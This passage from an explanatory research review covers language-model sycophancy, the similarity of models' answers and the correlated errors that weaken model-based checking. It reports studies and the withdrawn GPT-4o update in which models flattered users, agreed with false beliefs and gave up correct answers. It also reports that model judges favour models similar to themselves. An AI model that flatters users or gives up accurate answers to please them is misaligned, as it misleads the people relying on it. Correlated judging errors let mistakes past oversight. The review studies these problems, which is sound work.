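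The experiments suggest that developers can keep some of the warmth. A warm tone did not change how far approval shifted people's view of a quarrel, and validation without facts did not make political attitudes more extreme. A chatbot could tell someone that their anger is understandable and then describe how the quarrel might look to the other person. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments, approving replies did the latter less often than disapproving ones. Experiments like these can measure whether such a reply changes a decision, but they can't determine how much comfort a person ought to get. A rating taken at the end of one conversation also misses any harm that builds up slowly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report one such harm, which is that people come to find dealing with others harder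 and less rewarding over time.

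## Similar answers and shared mistakes across models

A chatbot's influence on one person matters more if it gives millions of other people nearly the same answer. Some studies of this similarity, or *homogeneity*, compare the poems, stories or ideas that models produce. Others use questions with one right answer to test whether different models make the same mistakes.

### Measuring similarity with embeddings

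Two answers can express the same idea in different words, so counting shared words misses much of their similarity. Most researchers therefore use *sentence embeddings*. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

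$$\cos(z_1, z_2) = \frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\|z_1\|\,\|z_2\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If each text were represented by only two numbers, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a cosine of 0.8.

To measure how much a model's answers vary, researchers send it the same prompt many times and average the cosine similarity over every pair of answers. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs. To compare two models with 50 answers each, they average over the 2,500 pairs that contain one answer from each model.

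A cosine of 0.8 does not mean that two texts share 80% of their content. Two answers to the same prompt usually have the same topic and a similar format and tone, which raises the cosine even when their ideas differ. A dispute over the best-known study of homogeneity centers on how much these similarities raise the cosine.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, and studied more than 70 models. For their main similarity figures, they had 25 of the models answer each of 100 requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so asking a second chatbot often added little variety.

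In Jiang and colleagues' best-known example, the 25 models wrote metaphors about time. The researchers described the 1,250 answers as forming two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They warned that long exposure to such similar answers could make human thought more uniform.

These requests leave room for variety. When 25 people compared two answers to the same request, they often disagreed about which was better. Automated raters, which developers use in preference training, matched people's ratings less well when people liked the answers about equally. This may be one reason training narrows a model's answers.

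Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a way of drawing tokens at random designed to increase variety. With min-p, 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. They concluded that developers would need to change how they train models.

### A stricter comparison

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity score means little without a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt would score higher than that, whoever wrote them.

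Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To tell ideas apart, they had Claude Fable 5 label each answer and, separately, grouped the answers by their embeddings. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 using the labels, with 20% above 0.8, and 0.72 using the groups, with 32% above 0.8. Two answers can therefore exceed the Hivemind study's threshold without sharing an idea.

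This baseline does not explain all of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs were above 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Some of the remaining difference may come from each model's own writing style, because Jiang and colleagues' pairs came from a single model, while Schaeffer and colleagues drew on answers from 43 models.

Another of Jiang and colleagues' measurements is hard to interpret for the same reason. They picked the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each request, and these came from about eight different models on average. The count would be one if the models had nothing in common, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the choice of model made no difference. Nobody knows what it would be if 25 people had written the answers instead.

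The most serious gap is the lack of human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that often does so may be copying human habits accurately rather than reducing their variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but did not use the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Counting ideas

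Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new metaphors from 15 mostly more recent models on 12 topics. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so newer models were not noticeably more varied by this measure. Claude Fable 5 then recorded what each of the 750 metaphors about time compared time to. It found a river in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the models they tested, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%.

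The description of two clusters was therefore wrong. The answers about time had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, so they look more alike than that description suggested. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics, so it is a poor guide to the others.

A useful summary of such results is the effective number of ideas. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that express idea $i$, the effective number is the exponential of the entropy:

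$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Three equally common ideas give an effective number of 3. If the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639, and the effective number is about 1.9. Two equally common ideas give nearly the same number, 2, so researchers should also report the share of the most common idea.

The effective number also depends on the counting method. It was 6.23 for all the metaphors about time, with each one counted separately when a model listed several. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, a river appeared in 85.1% and the effective number was 1.86.

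Jiang and colleagues published a revised version of their paper on 6 October 2026. It softens some of the wording but keeps the same similarity figures, and one passage still mentions "two primary visual clusters". The timing suggests that the revision was a response to the criticism but does not prove it.

### Asking for more variety

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the conclusion that developers must change how they train models. The failure of min-p does not show that every other change to a finished model would fail. An earlier reanalysis of human ratings had also found no evidence that min-p increases variety.

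All five tested rewordings of the request for a metaphor made the answers more varied by most of the embedding measures. One told the model to be a poet known for startling images, and another told it to predict what most language models would write and do something else. With the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that Claude could classify fell from 48% to about 35%.

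The evidence that prompting produced more ideas is weaker. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to about 4, but the increase was not statistically significant. Claude also failed to classify 39–45% of the answers to the reworded prompts, compared with 20% before the rewording. Those answers may contain unusual ideas or no clear idea, and the study did not measure quality. Prompting is still worth trying because it takes almost no effort, but greater spread in the embeddings does not guarantee more good ideas.

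### Comparing models with people in 13 languages

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) provides some of the missing human answers. It uses 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public collection of conversations in which volunteers had written about three answers to each prompt. Each of 23 openly available models then answered every prompt 50 times.

The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.657 between answers from two people. Answers from the same model were more alike than answers from different people in all 13 languages. Answers from different models were also more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque.

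One person asked the same question 50 times would also repeat themselves, so comparing one model with several people may seem unfair. Davey and colleagues reply that people usually hear from many other people but often consult the same chatbot. Comparing different models with different people avoids this problem, and the gap is then about half as large.

The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones, which gave them more room to cover the same points. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and compared short sequences of letters instead of embeddings. Answers from one model still overlapped about twice as much as answers from different people. But they did not repeat this check for answers from different models, so length may partly explain why those answers were more alike than answers from different people.

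The gap between a single model and people was larger in languages that the model translated well. Davey and colleagues see this as a trade-off between performance and diversity. The reason may instead be that models make more varied errors in languages they write badly. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in languages other than English, which made their answers less similar without adding any ideas.

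The study makes it more likely that models' answers vary less than people's, which the original Hivemind figures could not show. It did not label the ideas in either set of answers, so it does not measure how much of the difference is in ideas and how much is in style.

### When two models are both wrong

Researchers can use questions with known answers to separate harmless agreement from shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered incorrectly. They used existing results from two public rankings of models, both based on multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge.

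| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies.

The last column assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting, which is rarely true. If 183 is one of the options in the birthday problem, it will attract most of those who get the answer wrong. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and any model that errs has a 70% chance of choosing one of them and a 15% chance of choosing each of the others. Two erring models then match with probability

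$$0.7^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.54$$

This is well above one third, even though each model chooses independently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They calculated how far the pair's shared mistakes exceeded this baseline, on a scale where 0 means no excess and 1 is the maximum. The average across ten tests was about 0.14, so shared mistakes were still more common than expected. Some of this excess may come from hard questions that most models get wrong, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate rather than the difficulty of each question.

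They also found that models with similar answers to open-ended prompts did not necessarily make the same mistakes. The average excess was 0.141 for the pairs whose answers were most similar in meaning, as measured by embeddings, and 0.139 for the least similar pairs. The excess varied more with a measure based on file compression, which detects shared sequences of characters. It was 0.167 for the closest pairs on this measure and 0.086 for the furthest apart. A company that wants a second model with different weaknesses therefore cannot rely on embedding similarity to find one.

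Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, addressed a different problem, which is that two accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Their measure compares the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

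Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, and they choose the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong. The expected agreement is therefore about 65%. If the models actually agree on 75% of questions, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.28. The full measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option, not just their final choices.

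Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that similarity, measured by $\kappa_p$, rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. However, like Kim and colleagues, they assumed that models that answer incorrectly are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options.

### Why shared mistakes weaken checking

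Companies and researchers increasingly use one model to check another's work, and this works best when the two make different mistakes. Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong, and the second approves the first's answer only when it matches its own. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10 questions. With three equally tempting wrong options per question, they pick the same one on about three of those 10, so about three errors get through. If the second model is just as accurate overall but is also wrong on 50 of the questions the first one missed, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, 30 errors get through.

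Goel and colleagues tested whether model judges favour models that make similar mistakes. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 other models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right only 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy.

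Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. Less accurate models scored higher than they should have, because mistakes they shared with the key counted as correct. Models more accurate than the key scored lower than they should have, because they lost marks for correct answers where the key was wrong.

Shared judgements can also leave some job applicants without any interviews. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. Some may have been rejected fairly because they were unsuitable for the job. But when models make similar judgements, applicants whom one model underrates have less chance of finding a firm that judges them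 differently.

### Panels of judges

One possible remedy is to ask several models and take the majority answer. How much this helps depends on how independent their mistakes are, which researchers express as an effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula gives $n$ when $\bar{\rho} = 0$ and 1 when $\bar{\rho} = 1$.

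Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the effective number of judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

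The correct answer in this test was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed. Some of the models' shared "mistakes" may therefore be reasonable readings that only a minority of people preferred. Human errors were also correlated, though less strongly. Kohli reports an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators, depending on the set of questions.

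In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared small models with the leading models of 2026 as judges. Each model saw two responses to a prompt and chose the better one. The table shows the results on 400 pairs of responses. The six leading models are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three versions of Gemini.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
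|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six leading and five small | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges and slightly improved the majority's accuracy. The three most accurate models did better than this mixed panel, so diversity does not always compensate for weaker judges. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

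Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the strong correlation among accurate models. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions. Two models answer those 30 correctly but are marked wrong, and each makes 50 independent mistakes on the rest. Each model appears to make 80 errors, and independent models with that error rate would share about six. These two share about 33, roughly five times as many, although their real mistakes are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the answers in the key barely affected the correlation among small models. But small models make many more real mistakes, so errors in the key affect their results less.

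Errors in the answer key may also affect the finding that more accurate models share more mistakes, since these errors make up a larger part of an accurate model's apparent mistakes. Manually checking the questions that the best models all "fail" would show how large this effect is.

A vote can also do worse than the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence of how much the group knew, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

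*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and specialised models that score work against written criteria, so using a different kind of program does not guarantee independent errors. Possible causes include similar training and unclear criteria, but the experiment could not separate them. If unclear criteria cause the errors, adding another model will not correct them.

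### People who write with AI

The effect of AI on the variety of human writing is a separate matter, because people can reject or change a model's suggestions. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

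Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which covered suitability for readers and publication, by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test gained the most, while the highest scorers gained little or nothing.

But the stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with access to one AI idea and by 0.72 points with access to five. These increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores in the group without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using AI while readers as a whole get less variety.

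Unlike the Hivemind study, this experiment had a human baseline, and its random assignment makes it good evidence that the AI ideas caused the change. But the change was small, and all the ideas came from one model. Writers who used different models might produce more varied stories, since Davey and colleagues found more variety between models than within one. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Padmakumar and He that also found less varied content when people wrote with a model trained to follow instructions.

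Doshi and Hauser measured only stories that people wrote with the AI's ideas available. To test Jiang and colleagues' larger warning about human thought, researchers would need to follow regular AI users over time and see whether their writing becomes more alike even when they work without it.

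## Which stages of training produce these tendencies

Tests of a finished model show how it behaves, but not which part of its training caused that behavior. To find out, researchers retrain a model with one thing changed, or test checkpoints, the copies that some developers save after each stage. Both methods require access to a model's parameters, so most of the evidence comes from small open models. This evidence suggests that the three tendencies have different origins. Reasoning errors depend most on the base model, much of sycophancy is present by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and answers seem to lose variety mainly in preference training.

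### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's cognitive biases come from pretraining or from supervised fine-tuning. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different collections of instructions, and fine-tuned each one on both collections, three times per collection with different random settings. Models fine-tuned on the same instructions should have similar biases if the biases come from fine-tuning, whereas models with the same base should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

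Each model received scores for 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' tests. The distance between two models' scores measures how much their biases differ. Models built on the same base model were 1.18 apart on average, and models built on different ones were 1.33 apart. The instructions used in training mattered less. Models trained on the same instructions were 1.24 apart on average, and models trained on different ones were 1.28 apart. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

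Sharing a base model consistently brought the scores closer together, but only by about 11%. Chance also affects the scores. When Itzhak and colleagues averaged their three repeats and compared the result with the developers' own fine-tuned model, the scores correlated at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A bias score from a single training run therefore poorly predicts the score from another run of the same recipe.

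OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so some of the effect attributed to pretraining may come from architecture. Llama 2 and Mistral have more similar designs, so the result for them is better evidence that the text matters, though it cannot identify which text.

Fine-tuning still matters, because some biases appear only after it. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows. On valid arguments, the base versions of OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instructions between the two models, most OLMo models still scored negative and most T5 models still scored positive. They infer that pretraining creates a hidden bias and fine-tuning makes it visible. Alternatively,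 the base models may already have the bias but follow instructions too poorly for the test to detect it.

If pretraining is the main source of these tendencies, the remedy would be to change the pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues recommend this but did not try it, because pretraining is expensive. Researchers have mostly tested remedies that are applied to finished models, such as telling a model to restate an anchor. These have had small effects or sometimes reduced accuracy. Song and colleagues add that a bias reduced in one context often returns in another.

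In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) doubt that cleaner text would be enough. They point to studies in which models showed stronger biases than people, and to models' preference for AI-written text, which they are unlikely to have learned from human writing. They want developers to give bias researchers checkpoints from each stage of training, which would allow tests like Itzhak and colleagues' on leading models.

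### Order effects from the architecture

Some order effects may come from the architecture instead, because each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A simplified calculation shows how this can favour whatever comes first. Suppose a model reads four tokens. At each layer, it replaces its internal record of each token with the average of that record and all the earlier ones. After one layer, the last record contains equal parts of all four tokens. After two layers, the first token's share of the last record is

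$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.52$$

while the fourth token's share is only 1/16, or about 0.06. The first token gains because every later record already contains some of it.

Real models learn how much weight to give each token, so training can strengthen, cancel or reverse this advantage. That may be why some models favour the first option on a list while others favour the last answer shown. Users can ask a question with the options in both orders and average the answers, which evens out the effect of position but takes twice as many queries.

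### Do raters reward agreement?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters prefer answers that agree with the user, and preference training teaches models to give such answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's rating data. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of that choice. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

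Sharma and colleagues then studied Claude 2's preference model, which predicts raters' choices. They tested it on 266 misconceptions, each with one response that agreed with the user and one that corrected the misconception. The model scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the model's bias toward agreement, because the agreeing response was the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare correction gave no explanation. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing response higher in 45% of cases.

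Using this preference model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly gave biased feedback on users' work and repeated their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the preference model only to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes and agreed with their false beliefs less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that the earlier stages of training, which the usual explanation leaves out, probably contributed too.

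To reduce sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues added an opening exchange to the text that the preference model scored, in which the user asks for truthful answers. The modified preference model chose less sycophantic answers than the original. But a preference model can only choose among the answers it receives, so it cannot always avoid a sycophantic one. The researchers had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. Claude 2's preference model picked a sycophantic answer for about 75% of these misconceptions, and even an ideal judge had to do so for about 25%.

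### Testing every checkpoint

In November 2026, Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested the usual explanation directly in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They evaluated every major checkpoint of three open model families on SycEval, four of *ELEPHANT*'s measures of social sycophancy, and a test of agreement with users' stated opinions. In the table, the SycEval scores count only changes from a right answer to a wrong one, and the social scores are averages of the four *ELEPHANT* measures. All scores are percentages, and 50% is neutral on the opinion test.

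| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
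| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine cases, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was 0.3 points.

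Sycophancy appears at different stages of training depending on the test. Base models abandoned right answers most often, and all three models did so less after supervised fine-tuning. For SmolLM3, though, the rate had dropped to 24.5% in an intermediate stage before fine-tuning raised it again. Social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points during supervised fine-tuning, mainly because models became more validating and less direct. The base models already commonly accepted the user's framing.

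Base models, which had not yet been rewarded for pleasing anyone, also matched the user's opinion about 71–72% of the time. Learning to predict text could by itself explain this, because a text that begins with a person describing their conservative beliefs is likely to continue with conservative opinions.

OLMo 3 is the main exception to the overall pattern. Its opinion score rose by 8.0 points in supervised fine-tuning, 2.2 in preference training and 11.7 in the final stage, which used checkable rewards. Its SycEval score also rose by 7.4 points over the two stages after supervised fine-tuning. The cause is unclear, because there is no obvious reason why rewarding correct answers would favour agreement. Expressing an earlier opinion score as a percentage of the final one also understates the later rise, because 50% is neutral on this test. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 had 85% of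 its final opinion score, but only 68% of its final distance above 50%.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They measured sycophancy as the average difference between a model's internal activity when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed. Artificially increasing this difference made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic but barely affected OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly the training examples produced the same activity. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from supervised fine-tuning.

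This part of the study is weaker than the checkpoint tests. High-scoring examples often contained words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the measure may partly detect a cheerful tone. Counting examples also understates the role of preference training, which teaches a model by contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones, as the usual explanation predicts.

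Preference training could also be the original source of some sycophancy that appears at earlier stages. Much of the fine-tuning data came from leading models that had already gone through preference training, so a small model that imitates their answers may copy their sycophancy too. The study can help a developer decide where to intervene because it shows when these models became sycophantic, but it doesn't show where the behaviour first came from. The models studied have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may develop differently.

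### What the ratings reward

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, examined the ratings themselves. A language model placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

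| Rating data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement. Sharma and colleagues also analysed HH-RLHF, so some of the effect they found probably came from raters rewarding agreement with users who were right. A model trained on such data could still learn to agree with users whether or not they are right.

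Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its voters strongly preferred answers that agreed with invalid claims about moral and personal matters. These voters are real users judging answers to their own messages, while HH-RLHF used paid workers acting as users. People may be more likely to reward agreement when the mistaken claim is their own.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested replacing the human raters with a language model. They selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and had Claude write grading criteria for each. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". A small Llama model trained to satisfy these criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its replies, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria that favoured the opposite values. The gap is small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew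 throughout training. For 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. A developer can therefore avoid some sycophancy by checking whether the grading criteria reward agreement as a form of kindness.

The largest effect in the study came from the prompt rather than from training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation between the user's profile and the question weakened the effect.

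Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the profile when a task calls for correcting facts. This would probably reduce agreement, but it would also discard details that might make an answer more useful, a loss they did not measure. They used invented users and questions designed to elicit agreement with those users, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary use.

### Training for warmth

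Supervised fine-tuning can make a model more sycophantic even when developers only want to change its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

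Warmth training raised the models' error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average across questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, about 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the question contained both a false belief and an emotional remark.

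To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but that explained little of the difference. The warm models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. The one exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

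GPT-4o may have changed more than the tone when it rewrote the replies. Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o also softened some corrections, the models learned to do the same directly from the rewritten replies. But prompting models to be warm, without fine-tuning, also reduced accuracy, though by less and not as consistently. This supports their suggestion that models associate warmth with avoiding disagreement, as human writing often does.

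Cold training avoids the loss of accuracy, but the model then lacks the warmth that many users want. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They did not test this, so it is unclear how much accuracy a developer could keep in a warm model.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

These problems appeared on a large scale after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By 27 April OpenAI had seen that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's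 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so readers cannot tell from its account how much the ratings contributed.

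OpenAI's account is compatible with the checkpoint results. Preference training can raise or lower sycophancy depending on what it rewards, and OpenAI had added a reward based directly on users' judgments of their own conversations. Users also judge their own conversations in Chatbot Arena, where voters most favoured unwarranted agreement.

The update also passed OpenAI's checks before release. Its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly wrong, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will include such tests and that behaviour problems can block a release even when users like the model. The company may lose some user approval by doing this, since approval was part of the reason it released the update.

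### A preference for familiar text

There is more evidence that preference training contributes to homogeneity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that answers stayed varied through supervised fine-tuning but lost their variety in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After that stage, between 40% and 79% of questions in Lin and colleagues' TruthfulQA produced answers that all had the same meaning. Many of those questions have one correct answer, so the drop in variety between the two stages is better evidence than the percentages alone. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can make answers either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

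Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that the cause is a habit of the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\epsilon$ is noise. The probability that a base model gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, is a measure of its familiarity. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more familiar of two equally good answers earns a higher reward.

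The estimate of $\alpha$, from 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct, was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of familiarity and 0.65 with another, so raters found the more familiar responses more helpful. But familiarity may not be the reason, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clearly organised answer can be both more probable under a base model and more helpful.

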